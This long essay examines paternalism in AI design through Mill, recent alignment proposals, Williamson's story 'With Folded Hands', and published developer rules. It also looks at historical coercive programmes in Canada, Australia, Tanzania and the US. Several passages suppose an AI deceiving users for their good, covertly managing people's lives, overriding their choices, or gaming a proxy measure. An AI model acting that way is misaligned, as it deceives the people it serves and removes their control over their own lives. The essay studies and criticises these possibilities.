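The man who writes to his sister at midnight might never ask his chatbot to argue with him. Its developers could decide for him and train the chatbot to hold back every user's angry messages until morning. That would be paternalism, which means interfering with people's choices for their own good without their consent. Most people accept some paternalism. Parents make small children brush their teeth, and many countries fine drivers who don't wear a seat belt.

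### The case for choosing for people

In *Against Autonomy* (2013), the philosopher Sarah Conly argued that governments should ban cigarettes. Most smokers want a long and healthy life, and smoking makes that less likely, so a ban would help them reach a goal they already have. Conly would allow such a law only if it served people's own long-term aims, worked in practice and did more good than harm. Psychology gives her argument some support, because people can make predictable mistakes even when they know the facts, as the students in the housing lottery did.

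A superintelligence might do this job better than a law can, because a ban treats a woman of 89 who loves smoking the same as a boy of 17 who is trying to impress his friends. A machine that knew them both could leave the woman alone.

Some things also seem good for people who don't want them, as objective-list theory holds. A boy who has never had a friend may not miss having one, but few parents would conclude that he doesn't need one.

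Nobody can build a neutral machine. A pension form has to assume something about people who leave it blank, and a chatbot that sends whatever a user types at midnight favours what he wants then over what he will want in the morning. Designers therefore cannot avoid influencing people, but they can still let people change the choices made for them.

### Two proposals from 2026

Laukkonen and colleagues, who want AI to support human flourishing, compare today's safety research with early psychology, which studied mental illness much more than living well. A model can obey a growing list of prohibitions and still do its users little good. Developers who rely only on prohibitions also have to fix each fault separately, sometimes after it has hurt someone. Laukkonen and colleagues hope that a model with a positive aim would avoid faults such as flattery without needing a rule against each one.

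They answer the charge of paternalism by asking who chose the goal. In "consented guidance", users authorise a system to align their immediate actions with their deeper goals, as when a man asks his phone to block betting sites. In "technocratic imposition", somebody else defines or enforces those goals. People who just want a system that follows instructions should be able to have one.

This is a good answer for the man with the phone, but it gives up much of the case for paternalism, because a gambler who never asks for the block gets no help. It is also unclear who has to consent, since Laukkonen and colleagues want both individuals and communities to choose their goals. Suppose a village wants its AI tutors to prepare girls for marriage, and one girl wants to be an engineer. Somebody has to decide whether the tutor follows the village's choice or hers. Laukkonen and colleagues favour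 many separate centres of oversight, which would help her if she could reach a tutor the village did not control.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, are more willing to overrule what people want. They point out that people say they want accurate and honest AI but reward answers that feel right. Some widely held attitudes also keep bad institutions going. In a survey of Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt, about nine in ten people said getting jobs through personal connections was common. Relying on connections is a reasonable response to a corrupt system, but an AI trained to fit local habits would help keep that system in place.

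Kazeev and Phan propose a minimum standard that stays the same everywhere. The AI should be as competent as possible at achieving the user's goal while remaining factually accurate, honest and lawful. Beyond that, it should adapt to people's values, such as whether they think a career matters more than living near their parents.

Kazeev and Phan also identify what they call a "paternalism loophole" in their own plan. A machine rewarded for good outcomes has a reason to lie to people for their benefit. Suppose a woman training for a marathon has a 40 per cent chance of finishing if the machine tells her the truth about her chances, and a 60 per cent chance if it exaggerates them, because she will be more confident. If the developers only took off ten points for a lie, lying would still score higher, by 50 to 40. They therefore make honesty a constraint, so that no benefit can justify a lie.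 The machine may still choose its emphasis and timing, as an honest doctor does when giving bad news.

The constraint rules out deceiving people for their own good, but not forcing them. A machine could lock away a smoker's cigarettes and truthfully say so. Locking them away would probably be illegal today, but a parliament could permit it. Defining success by the user's own goal gives stronger protection, and makes the proposal less paternalistic than its subtitle suggests.

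The floor also leaves gaps. Kazeev and Phan object to an AI that goes along with parents who hit their children, which parents may lawfully do at home in more than 130 jurisdictions. If a father believes that smacking is necessary to raise a child properly, the machine has to correct him to be accurate. But suppose he thinks smacking is his religious duty, whatever its effects, and asks how to do it within the law. The machine could help him without any error, lie or crime. It would have to care about the child to refuse, and the floor does not mention children.

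### Mill's arguments

John Stuart Mill made the classic case against paternalism in *On Liberty* (1859). He held that society may use force against an adult to prevent harm to others, but not for the adult's own good. People may still warn, argue and plead. If a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, someone may pull him back, since he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky and he knows it, Mill thought he should be free to cross.

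One of Mill's reasons for this view was that people usually know far more about their own circumstances and feelings than anyone else does, and care more about how their lives go. He thought that when society interferes in someone's private life, it will probably do so wrongly and in the wrong place.

Mill also valued choosing for its own sake. People develop judgement, self-control and a character of their own by making decisions, as they develop muscles by using them. He imagined "automatons in human form" that could build houses, grow corn, try cases and even say prayers. He thought replacing even the imperfect people of his own day with such machines would be a considerable loss, because it matters what people are like as well as what gets done. He also wrote that a person's own way of arranging life is best "because it is his own mode".

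Mill's remaining argument is that people can learn from how others live. Nobody knows all the good ways to live, so society needs what he called "experiments of living". If a couple give up their jobs to run a smallholding, their neighbours can see whether that life suits the couple. A society that enforced the best way of life it knew would stop finding better ones.

### If the machine knows people better than they know themselves

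Suppose a machine has followed a woman's life since childhood and can predict far better than she can how satisfied she would be in any job. Mill's argument from knowledge then loses much of its force, but not all of it, because the argument also depends on motives. The machine may know what would make her happy but serve a company that earns more when she stays online. There may also be no fact about which job is right for her until she chooses. If she could come to love either teaching or nursing, and choosing one would shape what she cared about, the machine can describe both futures without finding that one was right for her all along.

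The value of making a choice doesn't depend on whether a person chooses well, so better predictions don't reduce it. But a designer who just adds choice to the list of goods may protect it badly. Suppose a woman with forty years of decisions ahead of her wants to climb a mountain, with a 5 per cent risk of death. She would lose two of those years on average, so a machine that maximised the number of choices in her life would keep her off the mountain to preserve her later choices. It would let her go only if it treated her decision as a limit on what it may do, which is how Kazeev and Phan treat honesty.

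If choosing matters only because it trains people's judgement, a superintelligent AI could provide that training by letting people make small mistakes and secretly preventing large ones, as a parent does with a toddler. Many adults would feel cheated if they found out, which suggests that they want real control over their lives as well as practice at making decisions.

Experiments in living would matter less if a machine could work out how every way of life would turn out. Even then, it would need a standard for judging the results, and people often revise their standards after seeing a new way of life up close. If the machine chose for everyone, its mistakes would also affect everyone. Suppose a thousand families choose independently how to bring up their children, and each has a 30 per cent chance of choosing badly. About 300 will choose badly, but they can learn from the other 700. If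 a machine instead chooses one method for all of them, with a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the expected number of failures falls from 300 to 50. But there is a 5 per cent chance that all thousand families fail, with nobody nearby who has tried anything else. The machine's method may well be worth that risk if the families can change methods later, but it is much harder to defend if they can't.

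Mill, who worked for the East India Company for 35 years, did not apply his principle to children or to the peoples of societies that he called backward. His test was whether people could improve through free and equal discussion. Adults would keep that ability if a superintelligence arrived, so its far greater knowledge would not put them in the position of children.

### What a short list leaves out

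A designer who accepts that some things are good for people still has to say what they are. Yudkowsky has argued since the early 2000s against people who think they have found a few moral principles that would be enough for a powerful machine. Any short list leaves out most of what people value, because people rarely think about a value until something threatens it. In a 2009 essay, he imagined a machine with every human value except the dislike of boredom. It might find the single best experience and repeat it forever. He compares this to getting nine digits of a ten-digit phone number right, which doesn't connect the caller to someone 90 per cent like the right person.

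Omissions do more damage when the machine is a maximiser. Suppose people value health, knowledge, friendship, privacy and play equally, and the machine has 100 units of effort to divide among them. The value of each good is the square root of the effort spent on it, so returns diminish. The designers list only health and knowledge.

| | Value by the designers' list | Value of all five goods |
|---|---|---|
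| 20 units on each of the five | 8.9 | 22.4 |
| 50 units each on health and knowledge | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The machine chooses the second plan. The world has improved by more than half by the designers' measure, but people have lost over a third of what they value. The second plan scores zero if the values of the five goods are multiplied instead of added, because a life without friends is then worth nothing, however healthy it is.

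Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied a general version of this problem in 2020. They proved that, under certain assumptions about limited resources, a machine that maximises an incomplete list will eventually make things worse, and may do so without limit. Outcomes in their model were better when people could keep updating the list or when the machine had to avoid disturbing things the list left out.

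Critics doubt that human values are so fragile. In 2019 the researcher Katja Grace pointed out that nobody can write down what makes a picture look like a human face, yet machine-learning systems had learned to produce convincing faces. A machine might learn values in the same way and get them nearly right, with errors no larger than the differences between decent people. This is a good reason not to write values out by hand, but it is less reassuring if the machine searches for extreme outcomes, because those are least like anything in its training.

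A list of goods can also be useful if the machine doesn't try to maximise them. Nussbaum wants governments to bring everyone up to a decent level of certain goods and then leave people to live as they like. A machine that stopped once everyone had clean water and schooling would have no reason to abolish play.

### "With Folded Hands"

In Jack Williamson's 1947 story "With Folded Hands", robots called humanoids take a short list of goals to an extreme. They arrive in a small town with a directive "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They cook, clean, drive and build better than people can. But they also stop people from using kitchen knives, cars and razors, and from playing most sports, because these are dangerous. Underhill, who used to sell less capable robots, isn't even allowed to shave himself.

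Underhill's lodger, an old man called Sledge, turns out to be the humanoids' inventor. He built them after seeing what his earlier discoveries had done in a war, and he now tries and fails to destroy the distant machine that controls them. The humanoids operate on his brain, and he wakes up cheerful, with no memory of having invented them. Underhill understands that they will operate on him too if he complains, so he tells them he is perfectly happy, and on the drive home he has nothing left to do but fold his hands.

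The directive contains much of what people might ask for, including obedience. But the humanoids treat guarding people from harm as more important than obeying them, and almost every activity carries some risk. Adding happiness to the directive would not have helped Sledge, since the operation made him happy. Adding freedom might have helped, if the humanoids had understood it as leaving people alone rather than as another thing to manage for them.

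The story is fiction, and its humanoids understand surprisingly little about people for machines that can run a whole town. A machine that knew boredom and helplessness are harmful too might give Underhill difficult carpentry and a carefully measured risk of cutting his thumb. His life would be better than it is in the story, but the machine would still decide how much danger he could face.

### If an earlier society had fixed its values

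Even the best list people could write today might contain mistakes that nobody alive would notice. Imagine that the Athenians of the fourth century BC had built a superintelligence and asked it to preserve their idea of a good life forever. Some of their values were admirable, such as courage, friendship and the love of argument. But most Athenians took slavery for granted, and Aristotle argued that some people were slaves by nature. A machine with Athenian values would have put down every slave revolt and perhaps discouraged people from reading the arguments against slavery. Fixing values or institutions so firmly that later people cannot correct them is called lock-in.

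The argument against locking in Athenian values does not assume that history always moves towards the truth. This matters because a sceptic might say that the Athenians look wrong to us because we judge them by our own values, and that they would probably have been appalled by modern cities. Aristotle's defence of slavery rested partly on the claim that slaves could not plan their own lives. Athenians could have discovered that this was false by listening to them. A machine with Athenian values locked in would have kept supporting slavery even after this reason for it had been disproved. People today presumably hold some beliefs that rest on similar mistakes, and we would have to be remarkably lucky to be the first generation without a serious moral error.

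Human institutions have tried milder forms of lock-in. The United States Constitution stopped Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and barred amendments to that clause before then. Germany's 1949 constitution forbids amendments that would remove its protection of human dignity. Many people would condemn the American clause and defend the German one, so their view of binding the future must depend partly on what the clause protects. But in both cases, people who disagreed strongly enough could break the rules or replace the constitution. A superintelligence that enforced its values perfectly would remove that possibility.

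Refusing to lock anything in is also dangerous, since later generations could bring back slavery. A designer might try to protect only the means of correcting mistakes, such as free speech and elections. These are values too, and some people reject them, but a society that keeps them can still discover that it was wrong about other things. Kazeev and Phan suggest something similar on a smaller scale. They would publish each version of their floor with the reasons for it, and let researchers, regulators and the people affected challenge it.

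### Government House utilitarianism

People can't challenge a rule they don't know exists. Utilitarians have long recognised that people may do more good if they don't think like utilitarians, as with Harsanyi's firm rule about promises. But somebody has to work out which rules to teach. In the introduction to their book, Sen and Williams describe an arrangement in which a small elite does the calculations and governs a majority who may not share its beliefs. They call it "Government House utilitarianism", after the official residence of a colonial governor.

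The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought it might sometimes be right to do something in secret that would be wrong to do or recommend openly. He added that the elite should keep this opinion fairly quiet too. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended him in 2010, arguing that if an act would do great good as long as nobody found out, the need for secrecy doesn't make it wrong.

An elite that hides its reasons never hears good objections to them. Hiding them is also disrespectful. If the governor tells villagers that a well is cursed because he thinks they wouldn't understand an explanation about cholera, he may save their lives, but he is managing them instead of treating them as people who can judge a reason.

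A colonial governor who deceives the people he rules needs clerks and soldiers, any of whom might reveal the deception, but a superintelligence could do the same without accomplices. It could tell everyone they were free while it arranged their jobs, friendships and elections to maximise well-being. Kazeev and Phan's honesty constraint would forbid most of this, whereas Sidgwick would have to judge the deception by how much good it did.

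### Nudging

Some paternalists want to improve people's choices without force or lies. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the nudge, a change in how options are presented that makes a particular choice more likely while leaving the others easy to take. A cafeteria can put fruit at the front and cake at the back, or a company can enrol new employees in a pension unless they opt out. Thaler and Sunstein's aim is to make people better off "as judged by themselves".

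The economist Robert Sugden objects that people often have no settled judgement for the nudger to follow. Suppose Jane takes fruit when the fruit is at the front and cake when the cake is. The manager can say that she really wants the fruit only by assuming that inside her is a perfectly rational Jane whose preferences do not depend on the display. Sugden and his colleagues think that psychology gives no reason to believe in this inner Jane. The inconsistency in her choices doesn't show which one was the mistake. If the manager puts the fruit in front because it is healthier, the manager is relying on a view about health, not on Jane's own judgement.

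Sunstein replied that many cases are easier than the cafeteria. For example, a driver who uses a satnav wants to reach the hospital and doesn't know the way. That seems right, but it doesn't resolve the cafeteria case. Sugden would rather give people a wide range of opportunities and let them act on whatever preferences they turn out to have.

Nudges by human officials are usually weak. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos examined 126 trials by two American organisations that design nudges for governments, and found an average increase of 1.4 percentage points in the behaviour the nudges were meant to encourage. A machine that knew each person's habits, moods and friends might present every option in whatever way would work on that person. Jane could still walk to the back of the cafeteria for cake, but that freedom would protect her very little if the machine could predict that she would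 never use it.

### The developers' written rules

AI companies already have to decide how far their models should defer to users, and several publish their rules. Anthropic has *Claude's Constitution*, and OpenAI has a Model Spec, which it has revised several times since 2024. This section uses the December 2025 version. Microsoft released a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct on 14 September 2026, which runs to 37 pages according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). All three documents distinguish users from the businesses that build products on a model, called operators or developers.

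| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Microsoft (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' choices | Respect people's decisions about their own lives, and generally favour autonomy when a legal activity endangers only the user | Say so if a plan seems to conflict with the user's wider goals, then normally follow the user's decision | Stay within the limits that operators set, and never expand the goal |
| Well-being | Consider long-term flourishing, and avoid flattery and any reliance that users would not endorse on reflection | Do not flatter users or encourage isolation and emotional reliance | Start from the premise that technology should advance human flourishing |
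| Order of authority | Anthropic, operators, users, with some protections that operators cannot remove | OpenAI, developers, users | The code, operators' policies, users' preferences |
| Being stopped | Claude may object but must not resist | Models must not try to avoid shutdown | Models must never resist |

Reece (2026) quotes the flourishing premise from the opening of Microsoft's draft. Most of the rules in published accounts of the draft concern control. Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, lists red lines that neither users nor operators can override, including bans on helping with cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, adds that models working on their own must have an agreed stopping point and need new permission to continue past it.

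On ordinary private choices, Anthropic and OpenAI come fairly close to Mill. If a smoker asks either company's model to find the cheapest cigarettes in town, the model may mention the risks but should then help. Anthropic goes further than Mill by asking Claude to consider which kinds of reliance people would endorse on reflection. That seems kind to a lonely man who talks to Claude all night, but Claude has to guess what he would think after reflecting, and its training will affect the guess.

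The companies partly avoid the problem of short lists, because none of them asks a model to maximise a few named goods. Anthropic relies heavily on judgement, and OpenAI explains its rules with many worked examples. Hennis reports that Microsoft wants a model to fail at its task if succeeding would seriously violate the code. Long documents leave things out too, but an omission can do less damage if the model stops when told to. These protections depend on whether training produces a model that behaves as its developers' document describes. Microsoft was not yet using its draft in training when it published it, but plans to use a revised version to guide its models from 2027.

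Publishing the rules is a direct answer to Government House utilitarianism, although operators can add instructions that users don't see. A woman who asks a bank's chatbot about loans may not know that the bank has told it not to discuss competitors. Anthropic lets operators keep such instructions confidential, but says Claude should not deny having them and should tell users what it cannot help with so they can look elsewhere. Users have had some influence on the rules, though the companies decided what to do with their feedback. Microsoft held a six-week public consultation, and OpenAI surveyed about a thousand people in 2025 and changed parts of the Model Spec as a result.

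The companies guard against lock-in mainly by keeping the ability to change their minds. They revise their documents and insist that people must be able to stop the models. Anthropic's reason is that a model may have flawed values or misunderstand its situation without anyone intending it. This is sensible while training remains unreliable, but it leaves the developer in charge of corrections. If a company's leaders came to hold terrible values, an obedient superintelligence would help them make those values permanent.

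Anthropic tries to guard against this by asking Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. But it also asks Claude not to resist retraining or shutdown, even when Claude disagrees. So if Claude refused to help, the company could replace it with a model that would.

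## Historical attempts to improve people against their will

Governments have often imposed their idea of a good life on people who did not want it. Canada and Australia took Indigenous children from their families, Tanzania moved millions of farmers into villages, and American states sterilised people whom doctors called unfit to be parents. The officials responsible usually said they were helping, and many believed it. They were less capable than a superintelligence would be, but they had far more power than the people they meant to improve.

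### Canada's residential schools

In the 1880s the Canadian government began building a national system of boarding schools for Indigenous children, which churches ran on its behalf. Officials thought European civilisation and Christianity were superior to Indigenous cultures, and that children would adopt them only if they lived away from their parents. The prime minister, John A. Macdonald, complained in 1883 that a child who went to school near home learned to read and write but kept the habits and ways of thinking of the people around him.

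The government was also motivated by land and money, according to the Truth and Reconciliation Commission of Canada's *Honouring the Truth, Reconciling for the Future* (2015). If Indigenous peoples were absorbed into the rest of the population, there would be no reserves and no treaties to honour. The commission heard more than 6,000 witnesses, most of them former pupils. It called the policy "cultural genocide", meaning the destruction of the practices and institutions that let a group continue as a group.

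Under regulations of 1894, an official who thought parents were unfit could send their child to a residential school. From 1920 the government could compel any First Nations child to attend one, although it never compelled them all. In the school year 1944–45, about 31 per cent of school-aged Indigenous children were in these schools. In 1892 the Department of Justice warned that a parent's signature on an admission form did not entitle anyone to arrest a runaway pupil, but the department in charge of the schools kept enforcing attendance rules without legal authority well into the twentieth century.

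At least 150,000 children passed through the system. Staff discouraged or forbade them to speak their own languages, kept brothers and sisters apart, and relied on the children's labour to keep the schools running. Some staff beat or sexually abused them. In 1937 the government spent only about $180 a year on each pupil, compared with $642 at a school for the deaf and $550 at a school for boys, both in Manitoba.

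The government knew early on that pupils were dying. In 1907 its chief medical officer for Indigenous people, Peter Bryce, published a report based partly on a questionnaire to the schools' principals. The fifteen schools that replied reported on 1,537 pupils, nearly a quarter of whom had died, mostly from tuberculosis. Of 31 pupils who had left one school, 22 had died. Bryce proposed turning the schools into sanatoria under his control, but the government thought this would cost too much and expected the churches to object. In 1910 it instead raised the schools' funding and set health standards, but inflation soon wiped out most of the increase.

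The commission counted 3,201 reported deaths between 1867 and 2000. CBC News' *Truth and Reconciliation chair says final report marks start of new era* reports that its chair, Murray Sinclair, thought the true number was much higher. In the early 1940s pupils were still dying at almost five times the rate of other Canadian children. Part of this difference came from the schools' crowded and poorly ventilated dormitories, which made the tuberculosis epidemic worse. But tuberculosis was also common on the reserves, where government policy had left many people hungry and badly housed.

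Parents objected from the start. In 1897, officials deposed a headman in what is now Saskatchewan for opposing the schools. He had pointed out how many children died at one of them and asked for a school on the reserve. Sixty years later, the principal of another school said it could never have a student council, because the more pupils understood government policy, the more they opposed it.

In 1970 parents occupied the Blue Quills residential school in Alberta because they wanted to run it themselves. More than a thousand people joined the sit-in, and the government agreed after 17 days. It had already begun to close the residential school system, but the last schools stayed open until the late 1990s. Former pupils sued the government and churches in what became the largest class action in Canadian history. The settlement paid compensation and set up the Truth and Reconciliation Commission,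 and the prime minister apologised in 2008.

### The removal of children in Australia

Australian officials in the early twentieth century expected Aboriginal people of full descent to die out. They wanted Aboriginal children with some white ancestry to grow up as part of the white population. In *Bringing Them Home report exposed the truth on the Stolen Generations*, Amnesty International Australia notes that governments claimed to be protecting children and saving them from neglect. Governments and employers also wanted servants and farm workers, and the institutions that housed the children mostly trained them for those jobs.

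The officials' powers varied by state. In Western Australia, a 1905 law made an official called the Chief Protector the legal guardian of every Aboriginal child, even those with living parents. In New South Wales, a 1915 law let a government board take Aboriginal children without first proving neglect in court, while white parents had the right to a hearing.

Australian police and officials took Indigenous children to missions, state institutions and, later, foster homes. Many children lost their language and their names, and some grew up believing that their parents were dead or had abandoned them. A national inquiry heard from 535 Indigenous people about these removals. Its report, the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Bringing Them Home* (1997), concluded that governments had forcibly removed between one in ten and one in three Indigenous children from 1910 to 1970.

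Estimates vary widely because officials kept poor records, and historians still dispute the number. One well-known estimate of 100,000 children comes from taking a third of the 303,000 Indigenous people alive in 1994. A tenth would be about 30,000. Neither figure is a count, because the 1994 population includes many people born after the policy ended and excludes many who had died.

The inquiry also looked at whether the children had gained the advantages officials had promised. It relied on a 1994 government survey, in which 29 per cent of Indigenous people taken as children described their health as fair or poor, compared with about 15 per cent of those who were not taken. Those who were taken were also about twice as likely to have been arrested more than once in the previous five years, and were no better educated. There was no sign that removal had done them any good, although it may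 not explain all of the differences in health and arrests, because officials did not choose children at random.

State governments had repealed most of the special removal laws by the end of the 1960s, after decades of campaigning by Aboriginal people. The state parliaments apologised between 1997 and 2001, and the federal parliament in 2008. Compensation came later and differed from state to state. Indigenous children are about 6 per cent of Australian children but, according to Amnesty International Australia, around 41 per cent of those now in state care. Some current removals protect children from real danger, but families who remember the earlier policy have good reason to distrust officials who say so.

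### Villages in Tanzania

Tanzania is a better test of good intentions. Its president, Julius Nyerere, wanted farmers to have schools, clinics, clean water and tractors. Most of them lived in scattered homesteads, and he thought the government could not supply these until they moved into villages. He also wanted them to farm together as socialists. He called the policy *ujamaa*, a Swahili word for familyhood, and insisted at first that nobody should be forced to join.

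Only 15 per cent of the population resettled voluntarily between 1969 and 1973, according to The Conversation's *The legacy of autocratic rule in Tanzania*. Late in 1973, Nyerere made living in a village compulsory. He led a one-party state with an army, a militia and control over famine relief, which officials threatened to withhold from anyone who refused to move.

The government had already suppressed a voluntary version of its own policy. In the south-west, young activists had set up 15 communal villages, and Nyerere had praised one of them as a model. When officials ordered each family there to grow an acre of tobacco, the villagers protested that it was too much work for no profit. In 1968 the ruling party banned their association and seized its property.

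Officials carried out the move very quickly. In a rehearsal in one region, planners had a single day to plan each village. Soldiers and militiamen loaded people's belongings onto trucks and burned many of their houses so that they could not go back. The political scientist James C. Scott says in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) that at least 5 million people moved. African Arguments' *Tanzania* (2020) mentions estimates of 80 to 90 per cent of the rural population. The higher figures probably include people who stayed where they were, because officials in some areas just gave existing settlements the new name.

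Officials put many of the villages beside main roads to make them easy for the state to reach, even where the soil was poor and wood and water were far away. According to Scott, about 60 per cent of the new villages were on dry land unsuitable for permanent farming. Farmers who now lived far from their fields could not guard their crops, and crowding helped cholera and cattle diseases spread. Tanzania had to import a great deal of food between 1973 and 1975, and Nyerere said the money spent on it would have bought a cow for every family in the country. Drought also contributed to the shortage, so nobody can say exactly how much of it the move caused.

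Not everyone remembers the villages badly. Lal (2012) interviewed elderly people in three villages in the south-east for *Self-Reliance and the State*. Some women were glad to have neighbours who would come if a thief broke in or a house caught fire. Others said that the authorities had forced them to move, that village leaders had stolen, and that the promised help had amounted to little. One man said the government had brought only fertiliser, which nobody in his village knew how to use.

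The villagers could not prevent the move, but they made much of the plan unworkable. They neglected the communal fields in favour of their own plots, sold crops unofficially, and left when they could. The government was unwilling to use the methods Stalin had used on Soviet farmers, and it abandoned the policy in the 1980s. Many people then tried to go home and found others farming their land. *Operation Vijiji and its Aftermath*, a 2018 study of one northern district, traces land disputes there up to 2006.

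### Sterilisation in the United States

Eugenicists believed that governments could improve the human population by controlling who had children. In the early twentieth century this was a respectable opinion among American doctors, scientists and social reformers. Eugenicists thought that people inherited "feeble-mindedness", a loose term that covered intellectual disability and often poverty or sex outside marriage.

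A 1924 Virginia law let the heads of state institutions sterilise inmates they judged to have a hereditary form of insanity or mental deficiency. The institutions also wanted to save money. They argued that many inmates could safely leave and support themselves if they could not have children, and that this would benefit the inmates as well as society.

The first person Virginia chose to sterilise was Carrie Buck, a young woman whose foster parents had sent her to an institution after she became pregnant. She said that their nephew had raped her. The men who wanted to sterilise her appointed the guardian who was supposed to defend her interests, as Teaching American History's *Buck v. Bell* explains. They wanted the Supreme Court to use her case to settle whether sterilisation laws were constitutional. Her lawyer, who had once been on the institution's board, called no witnesses.

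In 1927 the Supreme Court ruled against Buck by eight votes to one. In *Buck v. Bell*, Holmes (1927) compared sterilisation with compulsory vaccination and wrote that "three generations of imbeciles are enough", meaning Buck, her mother and her baby daughter. Doctors sterilised Buck that October, and she later left the institution to work as a servant.

More states passed similar laws. Over the century, American states sterilised more than 60,000 people, about 8,000 of them in Virginia. Doctors told Buck's sister Doris that they were removing her appendix, and she learned only in old age why she had never had children. The legal historian Paul Lombardo later found that Buck had done well at school before her foster parents took her out of it. Buck's daughter was on her school's honour roll before she died at eight. So the court had misjudged these women even by the eugenicists' own standards,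 though the operation would still have been wrong if all three had been intellectually disabled.

In 1942 the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law for sterilising certain criminals, but it did not overturn the decision against Buck. Karst (1986), in *Buck v. Bell 274 U.S. 200 (1927)*, calls that decision's authority doubtful. Sterilisation declined as geneticists rejected the science behind it, the public learned what Nazi Germany had done under its own eugenic law, and patients gained more legal rights. Virginia repealed its law in 1974, apologised in 2002 and agreed to compensate survivors in 2015, when few were still alive.

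### James Scott's explanation

Scott asks why plans to improve people's lives so often end in disaster. He begins with German forests in the late eighteenth century. The state valued forests mainly for the money from timber, so foresters learned to measure the timber and ignored the rest. They replaced the old forests with straight rows of a single kind of tree, all the same age, which were easier to count and cut. For most of a century the new forests were very profitable. But foresters had cleared the undergrowth and dead wood, and with them the insects, birds and mammals that helped keep the soil fertile. Growth slowed, and pests and storms did more damage because the trees were all alike.

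The foresters simplified their description of the forest and then changed the forest to match. Governments do the same with people when they assign surnames, draw up land registers or number houses. Scott thinks such simplifications are often useful. His example is a road between two towns in Connecticut, where people in each town name the road after the other town. If you crashed there and told an ambulance you were on the Durham Road, the driver would have to ask which one, because several nearby towns have a road of that name. Using the state's name, Route 77, would avoid that delay and could save your life.

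Simplified measures can also change what they measure. In Cato Unbound's *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), Scott describes a French tax on doors and windows. Officials used their number to estimate roughly how big a house was. Peasants then built houses with as few openings as they could, and he says their health suffered for more than a century.

Scott thinks the worst disasters require three further conditions. Planners must be very confident that science entitles them to redesign a whole society, an outlook he calls "high modernism". The state must be willing and able to use force, and the people it governs must be too weak to resist. He thinks the same ambitions can lead to useful reforms where planners have to negotiate with organised citizens.

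The plans fail because they leave out what only local people know. A Tanzanian farmer knew which field flooded, which crops grew well together and when the rains usually came. This knowledge was of little use in a village with different soil. Colonial officials in neighbouring Malawi had made a similar mistake when they told farmers to build ridges to stop soil erosion. The farmers refused, and later research showed that the ridges made erosion worse on their sandy soil. Even a factory depends on unwritten knowledge, so workers can almost stop production by following every rule exactly.

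Tanzanian officials also had a simple measure of success, the number of people in villages. Nyerere reported that it had risen from about 2 million in 1973 to 13 million a few years later. Regions competed to finish first, and a few truckloads of angry people at a site marked out with stakes counted as a village. An AI system trained on a proxy can likewise improve its score without achieving the goal the proxy was meant to measure.

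Scott's explanation fits Tanzania best, as might be expected, since it was one of the cases he wrote about. His third condition can still apply to Canada, Australia and the United States, although they were democracies, because a government can answer to most of its citizens and have almost unlimited power over the rest. Most First Nations people could not vote in Canadian federal elections until 1960 without giving up their legal status, many Aboriginal people could not vote in Australian federal elections until 1962, and Carrie Buck was in an institution that controlled her legal defence.

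His account of lost knowledge also explains less about Canada than about Tanzania. The Canadian government had Bryce's figures and the parents' complaints, so it knew that children were dying. Spending more would have saved many of them, but the schools would still have taken children from their parents to destroy their way of life. Better information can correct a plan if its aim is good, but otherwise it only makes the plan more efficient.

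### Scott's critics

In *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots* (1999), the economist Brad DeLong agrees with Scott about central planning but thinks Scott owes more to earlier economists than he admits. Friedrich Hayek had argued before and during the 1940s that no central planner could gather all the knowledge that individuals use in their work. DeLong also asks why Scott begins with German foresters rather than English farmers, who by the eighteenth century had learned through systematic experiments how to rotate crops and keep their soil fertile. Scott's cases show how ambitious plans can fail, but not how often, because he chose failures.

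Other critics defend the state's simplified view. In replies to Scott's 2010 essay, the economist Donald Boudreaux argues that standard names and measures help strangers trade and exchange ideas, and DeLong argues that a state cannot protect people it cannot see. Scott could accept both points, since he objects to simplification mainly when it comes with force and overconfidence.

Lal goes further. She thinks Scott and others overlook what made Tanzania's villages different because they treat them as one more example of what modern states do. Nyerere drew on African ideas of family and China's example as well as Western and colonial ideas. He also could not decide whether villagers should rely on themselves or on the government. Local officials and young party members, some of them villagers themselves, did much of the work, and they did it differently in different places, so the state was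 not a single planner.

She is probably right that Scott makes the state seem more unified than it was, but her interviews do not show that the plan worked better than he says. They suggest that people judged it by what happened in their own village, and that some still valued the government's promise of schools and clinics after the government had failed to keep it.

### Seat belts and salt

Some interference with people's choices has worked well. In 1970 the Australian state of Victoria became the first place to make drivers wear seat belts, and most countries now have a similar law. When Britain introduced one in 1983, the share of drivers and front-seat passengers who wore a belt rose from about 40 per cent to over 90 per cent. Parliament had passed the law for a three-year trial, and voted to keep it only after seeing the results.

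In a 2003 study of seat-belt laws across the United States, the economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav estimated that when belt use rises by 10 percentage points, deaths among people in cars fall by about 1.35 per cent. A law that raised belt use by 20 points would therefore prevent roughly one in 37 of these deaths. The effect was much smaller than the government had claimed, but it still meant hundreds of lives saved a year. Cohen and Einav found no clear evidence for the critics' fear that people would feel safer wearing belts and drive more carelessly.

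Iodine in salt had a larger effect on some people. Iodine deficiency can cause goitre, a swelling of the thyroid gland in the neck, and during pregnancy it can damage the child's brain. Switzerland began adding iodine to salt in 1922, and American companies followed in 1924. James Feyrer, Dimitra Politi and David Weil later compared American military recruits born before and after the change, in places with more and less natural iodine. They estimated that iodised salt raised IQ by about 15 points in the quarter of the population that had been most deficient in iodine.

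They also found a large rise in deaths from thyroid disease, mostly among older people in places where iodine had been scarce. So even this cheap and successful measure seriously harmed some people. American shoppers could at least buy plain salt instead, but many other countries have since made iodised salt compulsory.

### What made the difference

| | What it tried to change | Whom it applied to | Whether they could undo it |
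|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian schools | Language, religion and way of life | Indigenous children | Some relearned their language as adults |
| Australian removals | Family and identity | Indigenous children | Some found their families decades later |
| Tanzanian villages | Where and how people lived and farmed | Most rural people, but few in some rich areas | Many left, but some had lost their land |
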